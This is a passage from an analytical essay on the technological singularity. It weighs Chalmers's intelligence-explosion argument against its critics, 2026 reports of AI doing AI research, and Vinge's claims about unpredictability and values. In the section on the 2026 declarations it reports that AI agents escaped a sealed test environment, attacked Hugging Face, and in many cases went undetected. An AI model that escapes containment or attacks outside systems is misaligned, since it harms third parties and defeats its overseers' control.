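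Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. This timeline is far more cautious than that of Good, who expected his machine by 2000. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it too, and faster. Some philosophers object that an emulated brain would have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a system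 that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

The second premise depends on how people first reach human-level AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine the method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same weakness, since making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

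The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. It may be situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as a decision not to build these machines or a law against building them. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, perhaps because they saw that it was against their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent AI for fear of an intelligence explosion, the consensus was that it would not, because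 a foreign power would then develop it first. A lack of ability does not count as a defeater, which keeps the argument from being empty. A ban on research is a defeater, but if the design problem is too hard for any machine, one of the premises is false.

None of these premises mentions historical acceleration. A person who rejects every growth curve fitted to the past could accept all three. The curves don't support the premises and at most suggest a date. Chalmers doubted they were useful even for that, because he thought software was holding AI back more than hardware. Other proponents claim less. Muehlhauser (2012) argues only for a "good chance" that human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion.

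Faster hardware could add a speed explosion, an idea that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose that human-level programs design computer chips, and that each doubling of chip speed takes two years of the designers' own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and an infinite series of doublings would finish within four years. Chalmers accepts that physical law would stop the series before then, but sees no reason to think that human brains are close to the limits of speed or intelligence.

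### When self-improvement speeds up

Chalmers also describes how the proportionality thesis could fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The combined gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. If every generation instead gained 10 per cent, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

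Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, makes the same point with larger steps. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) describes a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first adds half of the system's original intelligence, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, the system can keep improving forever without its intelligence ever doubling.

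These examples count generations, but an explosion also depends on how long each generation takes. Suppose a machine needs 12 months to double its own research ability and then works twice as fast. But the next doubling may require more work than the last, because the easy improvements have already been made.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for endless doublings |
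|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 48 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | No limit |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | No limit |

In general, if each doubling requires k times as much work as the last and makes the machine m times as fast at research, then each doubling takes k/m times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if k is smaller than m, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if k is larger. Self-improvement therefore leads to an explosion only if research speeds up by more than the work grows. This can happen even if good ideas keep getting harder to find, but if they get harder to find too quickly, progress slows even though the machine keeps improving.

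### Do the growth assumptions hold?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that improvement would then stay fast while intelligence grew by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its proponents need to provide extraordinary evidence for it.

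Thorstad's first reason is that research gets harder. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where anglers catch the easy fish first and the remaining ones are shrewder and live deeper. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that using machines as researchers would not help, because the difficulty comes from the remaining problems and not from who works on them.

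The chip figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. At one doubling every two years, transistor density doubled about 21 times in that period, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If programs running on those chips had done all the research, and each doubling had made them 20 per cent more productive, progress would have accelerated. Rising difficulty therefore defeats the argument only if better computers make machines very little better at research.

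Thorstad thinks they add little. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points a decade improves their odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every decade. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. A better scale would measure how much research a system can do. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance grew exponentially, and METR's time horizons now come close to being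 one. But companies also spent far more on chips and staff while those horizons grew, so the trend does not show how fast a machine could improve itself on a fixed budget.

Bottlenecks are harder to answer. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a serious problem for the speed explosion, because mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity all take time, however fast the designers think. Even a limited speed-up would be an enormous change, since a tenfold one would fit ten years of research into one. Chalmers similarly replies that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

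The dispute is partly about how fast intelligence must grow to count as an explosion. Intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years. Thorstad thinks this is too slow, but it would satisfy Chalmers, who allows decades for each step. Thorstad's objections work better against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumed that a machine becomes easier to improve as it grows more intelligent. He cited Moore's law in support, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, when the effort had in fact grown eighteenfold.

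There is little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet this was enough for him to design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

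Walsh draws the same distinction in engineering. A program that learns to recognise speech does not learn to improve its learning algorithm, and people find it far easier to get better at one task than at learning in general. He also doubts that human intelligence is a special threshold. Those who say it is, because humans can design new intelligence, assume that we are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers has only a partial reply, that people can already program and can probably emulate brains, so they seem to be at a take-off point for some abilities.

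Two of Walsh's other arguments are weaker. He says speed alone is not enough, because a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. But the explosion is supposed to start from machines that can already do research. He also argues that exponentially faster computers cannot overcome problems whose difficulty grows even faster, and that some problems have no general solution. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more parts. But human researchers face the same limits and have improved AI anyway, mostly with shortcuts that work well in practice. Walsh agrees that shortcuts often work, though he thinks they have limits too.

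Walsh still predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI would arrive within thirty or forty years. But he thought that people might have to program much of it "painfully" themselves, so in his view superintelligence could arrive without any runaway growth.

Chaisson, the physicist who accepts superintelligence but denies that it would be a unique break in history, bases his view on a measure of complexity. According to Eden, he compares galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by how much energy flows through each kilogram per second. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting human body a little over 1, while the world economy uses about 40 watts per kilogram of human body weight. On this scale, superintelligence would be one more rise in a very long series.

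Chaisson's scale cannot be used to identify superintelligence, though, because a desktop processor of the 1990s already used more than a thousand times as much power per kilogram of silicon as a brain does per kilogram of tissue. A step that is ordinary on a cosmic scale can also be decisive for those who live through it. Eden quotes the philosopher Anders Sandberg's remark that "a tiny increment" in problem-solving and group coordination let humans leave the other apes behind. Chaisson's argument does not rule out a break in human affairs, which were the subject of Ulam's sentence.

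### AI in AI research

In 2016 Walsh wrote that deep learning had not improved itself, and that every advance in its algorithms had come from human intelligence. AI systems now do part of this work. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic reports that its own models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

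OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

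These figures come from companies that sell the systems, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code takes half of a research team's time and AI does 80 per cent of the coding instantly. The team is left with 60 per cent of its old workload and works about 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the code. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent.

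Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that AI has come further in carrying out experiments than in judging the value of the results.

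Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), deny that today's AI systems improve themselves. Training sets a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and using the model does not change them. Making a better model takes another training run, with new data that people have selected and tens of thousands of specialist chips. AI may write code or generate data for that run, but people start it.

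The fixed parameters matter less than they suggest, because in Good's and Chalmers's arguments each machine designs a successor and doesn't have to alter itself. Their observation that people still start and direct every round is stronger, because it means human work may still be a bottleneck. To test the returns condition, a company would have to measure whether each new model shortens the time to the next one, with staff and computing held constant. Nobody can work that out from shares of code or of projects.

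### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in late July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that agents running on its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post on recent advances that included the attack. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was more careful in May, when he said that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* His phrase implies that most of the change is still to come.

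Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, takes Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman's own words, in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, are vaguer. He describes progress along an exponential curve where no single moment stands out as the tipping point. But a smooth exponential has no break, so on this account "singularity" means no more than "acceleration". Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if the change is gradual and daily life still seems normal, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

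Altman had also written in 2025 that "we are past the event horizon". Bostrom gave this comparison some support when he told Business Insider, as The Week reports, that someone falling into a black hole would cross the horizon without noticing anything. The lack of a visible break therefore does not prove Altman wrong. But a physicist can calculate where the horizon lies from the black hole's mass, and nobody has a comparable theory of history, so the comparison gives Altman no way to know that he has crossed it. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared working with current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because the systems do not keep learning from experience.

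Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, named a more definite condition, an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reported in May 2026, in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, that he put the chance of this at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. Clark is forecasting the process Good described, which implies that it has not yet fully begun.

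In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. The table combines three of his definitions with Clark's condition and one from Brian Jackson, a technology analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed.

| Condition | Source | Position in 2026 |
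|---|---|---|
| AI builds its successor without people | Clark | Not met; people still start and direct each round |
| AI far surpasses people in all intellectual work | Good | Not met; Marcus counts at most two of ten expert-level feats |
| People merge with AI and become much smarter | Kurzweil | Not met |
| AI sets its own goals and can sustain itself | Jackson | Not met; the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing an assigned task |
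| Technology grows beyond human control | Marcus | Disputed |

Marcus's count may soon be out of date. Telling the Future reports that he made it before OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But one extraordinary result in mathematics falls far short of surpassing people at everything.

On control, Marcus argues that people can still switch these systems off, that a person at OpenAI started the test, and that the attack would not have happened with the usual safeguards in place. Jackson adds that OpenAI was able to shut the agents down. But people can't shut down agents they haven't noticed, and according to Telling the Future, hundreds left the test environment undetected. The incident is good evidence that OpenAI's control was weak, but it gives little reason to think that its agents had acquired purposes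 of their own.

Riemer and Peter, in the University of Sydney article, reject the idea of machines surpassing us, arguing that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers had anticipated this objection, and his argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It requires only that some one ability, such as programming, helps to build systems with more of that ability, and that other important abilities rise along with it. A machine with uneven abilities could therefore start an intelligence explosion if it were good at the right things. It is an open question whether skill in programming would bring scientific judgement with it, and the two rejected research results are a reason for doubt.

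Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, objects to an earlier step. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, the human-level AI in Chalmers's first premise would require another method. Language models could still help researchers find that method sooner, and Chalmers notes that self-improvement could in principle begin with a system well below human level.

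## The claim that existing knowledge would stop applying

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that if machines surpassed people, by whatever method, we would reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Another version of the essay has "our old models", which is slightly weaker because it leaves room for new ones. He thought it would look to people as if all the previous rules had been thrown away, perhaps in the blink of an eye.

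Vinge did not say which models he meant. People have models of the tides, the labour market and their neighbours' behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why all of these should fail together. He also gave different kinds of reasons for expecting them to fail.

### Animals, speed and the novelist's problem

Vinge supports this claim mainly by comparing humans with animals. He wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Elsewhere he used the example of a goldfish, which lives in a bowl someone designed and eats on a schedule someone set, though nobody could explain either to it. If superhuman minds were that far above us, explanations would not help us either.

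Vinge also based his argument on speed. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animal lives or dies, which takes as long as the events themselves. People can try out an action in their heads, and Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines would run such trials faster still, and developments that people had expected in a million years might arrive within a century. In one of his examples, a mind thinks a million times faster than the people guarding it. At that rate, it would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one week of the guards' time.

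Vinge himself, however, wrote that speed alone produces only "weak superhumanity". Like Walsh, he used the example of a dog's mind, and he doubted that running it faster would ever produce a human insight. He based his best guesses about the future on "strong superhumanity", which would require a different quality of mind. People could not keep up with a fast human-like mind, but with enough time they could still follow its reasoning afterwards.

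Vinge's remaining evidence was that science fiction writers had difficulty extrapolating, which he now described as "an opaque wall across the future". He had met the problem himself. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee with human intelligence, a character that a human author can write. When he later tried to write a similar story with a human hero, the magazine editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

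A fiction writer can portray a fast thinker by spending a month on a deduction that the character makes in a second. Portraying a deeper thinker is much harder, because the character cannot have a better idea than the writer. But this difficulty applies to writing scenes, which need particular decisions and words. A forecast can be more general, as when an economist forecasts the effect of a new tax without predicting what individual taxpayers will say.

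### Four meanings of "discarded"

The claim that our models must be discarded could mean at least four things.

| After the singularity, | Meaning | A familiar parallel |
|---|---|---|
| events are unpredictable | We cannot foresee what will happen | The weather on a given day next year |
| events are incomprehensible | We could not follow them even with an explanation | A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return |
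| our theories are false | They give wrong answers about the new conditions | The stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment that many economists believed in until the 1970s |
| our theories are useless | They remain true but no longer help with anything important | How far a team of horses can pull a coach in a day |

One of these claims can be true without the others. Meteorologists understand the weather well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next year. A false theory can also make correct predictions. In the 1470s, the astronomer Regiomontanus published tables that correctly predicted the lunar eclipse of February 1504, using a theory that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Columbus used the prediction to frighten the people of Jamaica into feeding his crew.

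Vinge's comparison with animals is an argument for incomprehensibility. The novelist's problem shows at most that nobody can predict a superior mind's particular choices. Faster change makes events harder to predict, but only gradually. Suppose someone can foresee twenty years' worth of change at today's pace. If the pace rises tenfold, the same foresight covers two years, and if it rises a hundredfold, about ten weeks. The person can't see as far ahead in time, but can still foresee the same amount of change, and there is no point at which prediction suddenly becomes impossible.

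None of these reasons shows that any theory would become false, although readers would most naturally take "discarded" to mean that, especially alongside the phrase about a new reality.

### The 1998 discussion

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity were too wide-ranging to examine any one point, so he organised a discussion in which Vinge's critics pressed him on what he meant. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson says he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge replied to each of them, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) published a version of the exchange in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

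Bostrom complained that writers used "singularity" for three separate ideas. Verticality is technological progress becoming extremely fast, Superintelligence is the creation of minds greater than human, and Unpredictability is a point beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three. But it is unclear whether he would say a singularity had taken place if progress became extremely fast and superintelligent machines arrived, but people had foreseen the results fairly well.

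Bostrom accepted that the first two might come true together, but he doubted Unpredictability. That claim goes much further than admitting that we know little about the distant future, because it implies that knowledge of it is impossible. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to bring about the singularity in one way rather than another, since nobody could tell which would turn out better.

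Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents competed, he argued, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And if a superintelligence kept the goals its makers gave it, which is a separate question, people could reduce the possible futures to a fairly small number by asking what those makers were likely to want. He called this the track hypothesis, because each goal would set history on a track towards the state of the world that best fulfilled it.

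He conceded that someone could know the goal and still know little about the result. If a superintelligence wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, nobody today could work out which arrangement of matter would produce it, or imagine how it would feel. These predictions are also less certain than they look. The prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy than it could find nearby.

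Sandberg complained that people would end discussion by saying that nothing can be predicted about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying to make predictions. The complaint does not show that the claim is false, because some inquiries really are hopeless. But people usually find that out by trying, which the fans discouraged.

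Hanson's own criticism was of Vinge's goldfish comparison, which assumes that all creatures can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence and that each is baffled by anything ranked much higher. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans acquired that ability with language, and a mind that can handle abstract descriptions should be able to follow a description of a better mind, at least in outline. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made the same point by comparing machines. An old computer and a new one differ in speed and memory, whereas a wristwatch differs from both in kind, and he saw no reason to believe that anything stands above us as a computer stands above a wristwatch.

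This is a good answer to the analogy, but differences in speed and memory can matter a great deal in practice. In 2016 three computer scientists announced a proof about Pythagorean triples that took up 200 terabytes, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Mathematicians still understand the method, know what the proof establishes and can check it by computer. We might similarly understand the outline of much of what superhuman minds did, but not be able to follow the details.

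Hal Finney, a programmer, considered what the comparison with insects implies. Insects may understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that includes people. Butterflies fly away from large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch them. Fleas, lice and cockroaches thrive by living with people, and ants can predict the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

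But insects acquired these instincts over a great many generations, as individuals with worse instincts died. The instincts also don't help against new dangers. Flying away does not protect a butterfly from insecticide, or from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow for reasons unrelated to butterflies. People would most need to predict actions of that kind.

### Vinge's replies

Vinge began his replies by summarizing his thesis in two sentences. He said that superhuman intelligence appeared to be a plausible result if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he did not expect anything to become infinite. A prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by "singularity", which he now described as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more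 complicated description is necessary. This is a much weaker claim than saying that our models must be discarded, because it still allows for a description.

He told Hanson that he had no conclusive argument for the stronger claim that superhumans would be unknowable, though his intuition still favoured it. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a tamer picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. It would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would draw on vast unconscious processing.

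Hanson accepted the description "qualitatively less understandable" and focused on timing. In a message to the list, he pointed out that most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants may be almost unimaginable in a billion years. He thought Vinge's view was radical because Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines. The timing also affects how much knowledge would be lost, since people can repair a model that fails slowly.

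Vinge supported the timing with his argument about faster simulation, which Hanson took to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. Hanson objected that economic growth had risen greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on growth. Finney answered that computers might have to pass some threshold first, because they still accounted for so little of the world's thinking. This answer allows for a sudden change but doesn't give the reason to expect one that Hanson had asked for.

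In another message, Hanson wrote that he would settle for a consensus that Vinge had not supported his claims with a coherent analysis, if Vinge could not or would not defend them. Vinge repeated his two sentences, and Hanson gave up. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

Some participants thought "horizon" was a better word. An earlier mailing-list post, *Re: Black Goo*, had objected that if failed prediction defines the singularity, anyone who found a way to make a useful forecast would no longer face one, however fast the world was changing. Vinge agreed that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon, but he still preferred "singularity" because "horizon" suggested earlier technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb. He expected this change to be more like the difference between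 a chimpanzee and a human.

He also objected that "horizon" implies a traveller who crosses it and remains the same person. A four-celled embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo crossed a horizon. Minds that could split and merge might have no lasting identity either, so there might be no "us" to arrive on the other side. This suggests that the change would be very large, but it has little to do with whether existing knowledge would still apply, because the laws of motion do not depend on whether anyone's identity persists.

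Vinge kept to the milder wording. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge, 2005). Orban recalls in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that in a 2008 interview Vinge spoke of a future that becomes difficult to comprehend.

### Predicting a stronger chess player

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong event-horizon claim with a chess computer's unforeseeable moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he uses chess again to show how much one can foresee. If he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some lesser grandmaster, he expects a game between them to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. His belief cannot be about their moves, because for either player he would guess whichever move looked best to him.

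Predicting who will win a chess game can be far more reliable than predicting the moves. A good club player rated 2,000 who faces Kasparov at 2,800 can expect Kasparov to take about 99 of every 100 points. Even if the club player could guess each of Kasparov's moves correctly half the time, the chance of guessing forty in a row would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky can predict the result because he knows what Kasparov wants and thinks he is good enough to get it. He compares this to riding in a strange city with a friend who is driving him to the airport. He cannot predict the next turn, but he is confident that the car will reach the airport.

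The example also applies to machines. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games. The post describes some of its moves as beyond the comprehension of the smartest humans, yet its writer would bet their life savings that it could win 100 games before the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Grandmasters later came to understand some of those moves by studying the published games, and they adopted several of AlphaZero's ideas, such as advancing a rook's pawn early to cramp the enemy king.

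Outside chess, this kind of prediction is harder. Kasparov's aim is public, and a chess player can only make legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not reach out and upset the board. A superhuman mind in the wider world might use physical effects that nobody has discovered, so people could not list its options even roughly. Knowing that such a mind will get what it wants helps only if one also knows what it wants. If two such minds opposed each other, a human spectator could not say which would win.

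### What would survive

The history of physics shows how a theory can be superseded and still be used. Einstein's theory of relativity replaced Newton's mechanics in 1905. The two differ by a factor that depends on speed:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of an object and c the speed of light. For an airliner, γ differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion, so engineers still use Newton's equations. At half the speed of light, γ is 1.15 and Newton's equations are badly wrong. They are false as a universal theory but remain accurate under the conditions in which people had tested them. Einstein's theory had to agree with them there, and so would any theory that a superintelligence devised.

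Existing knowledge could stop applying if a singularity took the world outside the conditions in which people have tested it. For physics, this mostly would not happen. Astronomers have checked its laws in distant stars, where it makes no difference whether humans are the most intelligent creatures on Earth. Logic and mathematics do not depend on that either. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and his proof covers programs of any intelligence.

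Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that people can learn a great deal about the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody ever will. In 1982 two groups showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only physics known since the 1920s. But such limits leave an enormous amount open; the speed of light, for example, limits how soon a message can arrive but not what it can contain.

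A superintelligence could predict further ahead than people can, but there would still be a limit, and people can know that in advance. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's warning that uncertainty accumulates quickly as forecasters look further ahead. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

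The theory of natural selection would also remain true. Where things copy themselves with small variations and compete for limited resources, the better copiers become more common, whether they are bacteria or programs. In 1998 Yudkowsky denied that evolution or game theory would survive, because a superintelligence could overrule evolution by force and there might be only one agent left, with nobody to play against. He may have been right about the circumstances, but game theory would still be true in a world with a single player, even though it would have nothing to apply to. The Australian writer Damien Broderick expected that little from the past would offer guidance except game theory and the laws of physics.

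Some economics would still apply, because matter used for one purpose is not available for another, however intelligent its owner. In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg cited the law of comparative advantage, under which even a group that is better at everything gains by specialising and trading with a less capable one. The less capable group might still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but on most farms that work no longer paid for their feed.

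Other economic models would need new assumptions, because most assume that a skilled worker needs about twenty years to grow up and learn. Sandberg (2009) reviewed models of the singularity, several of them based on standard growth theory, and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied. Economists reach that result by changing an assumption and keeping the rest of the model, so at least some existing models can be adapted to the world after the singularity.

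Knowledge of how people and institutions usually behave is the most likely to stop applying. In a world where nobody was more capable than a human being, people learned how long a research project takes, how many soldiers an army needs and which skills earn a good living. Most practical expertise and much of history and social science are knowledge of this kind. Vinge's claim is strongest here, and losing this knowledge would matter a great deal even if every law of physics still held.

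### Does the claim refute itself?

Vinge based his forecast on what people knew in 1993, including the trend in computer hardware and the course of evolution. It may seem odd to trust a forecast that depends on existing knowledge if that knowledge is about to stop applying.

Physicists can use a theory to find where it stops working without contradicting themselves, as they do with general relativity and black holes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes a related idea from the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote about "singular points" such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside. When something is balanced between two valleys, a push too small to notice decides which way it falls, which makes prediction impossible. In Maxwell's example, mechanics still identifies the point of balance and applies once the rock is moving, even though no one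 can predict which way the rock will fall.

The objection does succeed against the strongest form of the claim, that no present knowledge will apply after the singularity. This claim is itself about the time after the singularity, so if anyone knew it today, at least one piece of present knowledge would apply then, and the claim would be false. It might still be true, but nobody could know that it was.

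A defender could make an exception for that one statement. But the reasons for believing it also rely on assumptions about the time afterwards, namely that superhuman minds will go on existing, run on physical machinery and pursue aims of some kind. Vinge also inferred from the computer networks of his day that these minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and copy and merge parts of themselves. He could not consistently expect this while holding that computer science would stop applying.

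More limited claims avoid the objection. Someone can predict that events will be unpredictable in detail, as meteorologists do for next year's weather. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict today what people will only discover tomorrow, which would limit forecasts even without superintelligence. Someone can also consistently predict that particular theories will become false, provided the prediction does not depend on those theories holding afterwards. The objection also does not apply to the claim that much of our knowledge will become useless, or to Vinge's later claim that progress will be harder to understand than before.

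Vinge's practical advice also depends on keeping the claim limited. In his 2005 talk, he hoped for a transition that would take years instead of hours, and he recommended research on amplifying human intelligence so that people could keep up with events and perhaps guide them. This advice makes sense only if people can roughly foresee which ways of entering the singularity are likely to turn out better.

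## The claim that existing values and norms would lapse

In *Technological Singularity*, an annotated reprint of his 1993 paper, Vinge (2013) imagined a singularity that went as well as anyone could hope. People would become their own successors, live as long as they liked, and treat kindly those who chose to stay as they were. He thought that even then the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

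Vinge's reason was that this frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin connections between them. Human speech carries roughly 40 bits of information a second, so people know one another's thoughts only in outline. Minds that communicated far faster and merged parts of themselves would not fit that frame. Vinge thought they might also expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. It is hard to say what lying or selfishness would mean among minds that could share their memories directly.

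But Vinge went on to say that "certain notions of ethics would apply", and suggested there might be rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He added that much of what people value, namely knowledge, memory and thought, need never be lost. In his best case, knowledge of our roots would temper any injustice, which assumes that injustice would still be bad.

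In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would transform "the concepts that we rely on to give meaning to our lives", from business models to death. Death is his clearest case, because he expects people to live as long as they want. A promise to stay married for life, which now covers perhaps fifty years, might then cover a thousand. But a concept can be transformed without being abolished. Kurzweil also promised that technology would match and then exceed "the best of human traits", which is good news only by the standards people already have.

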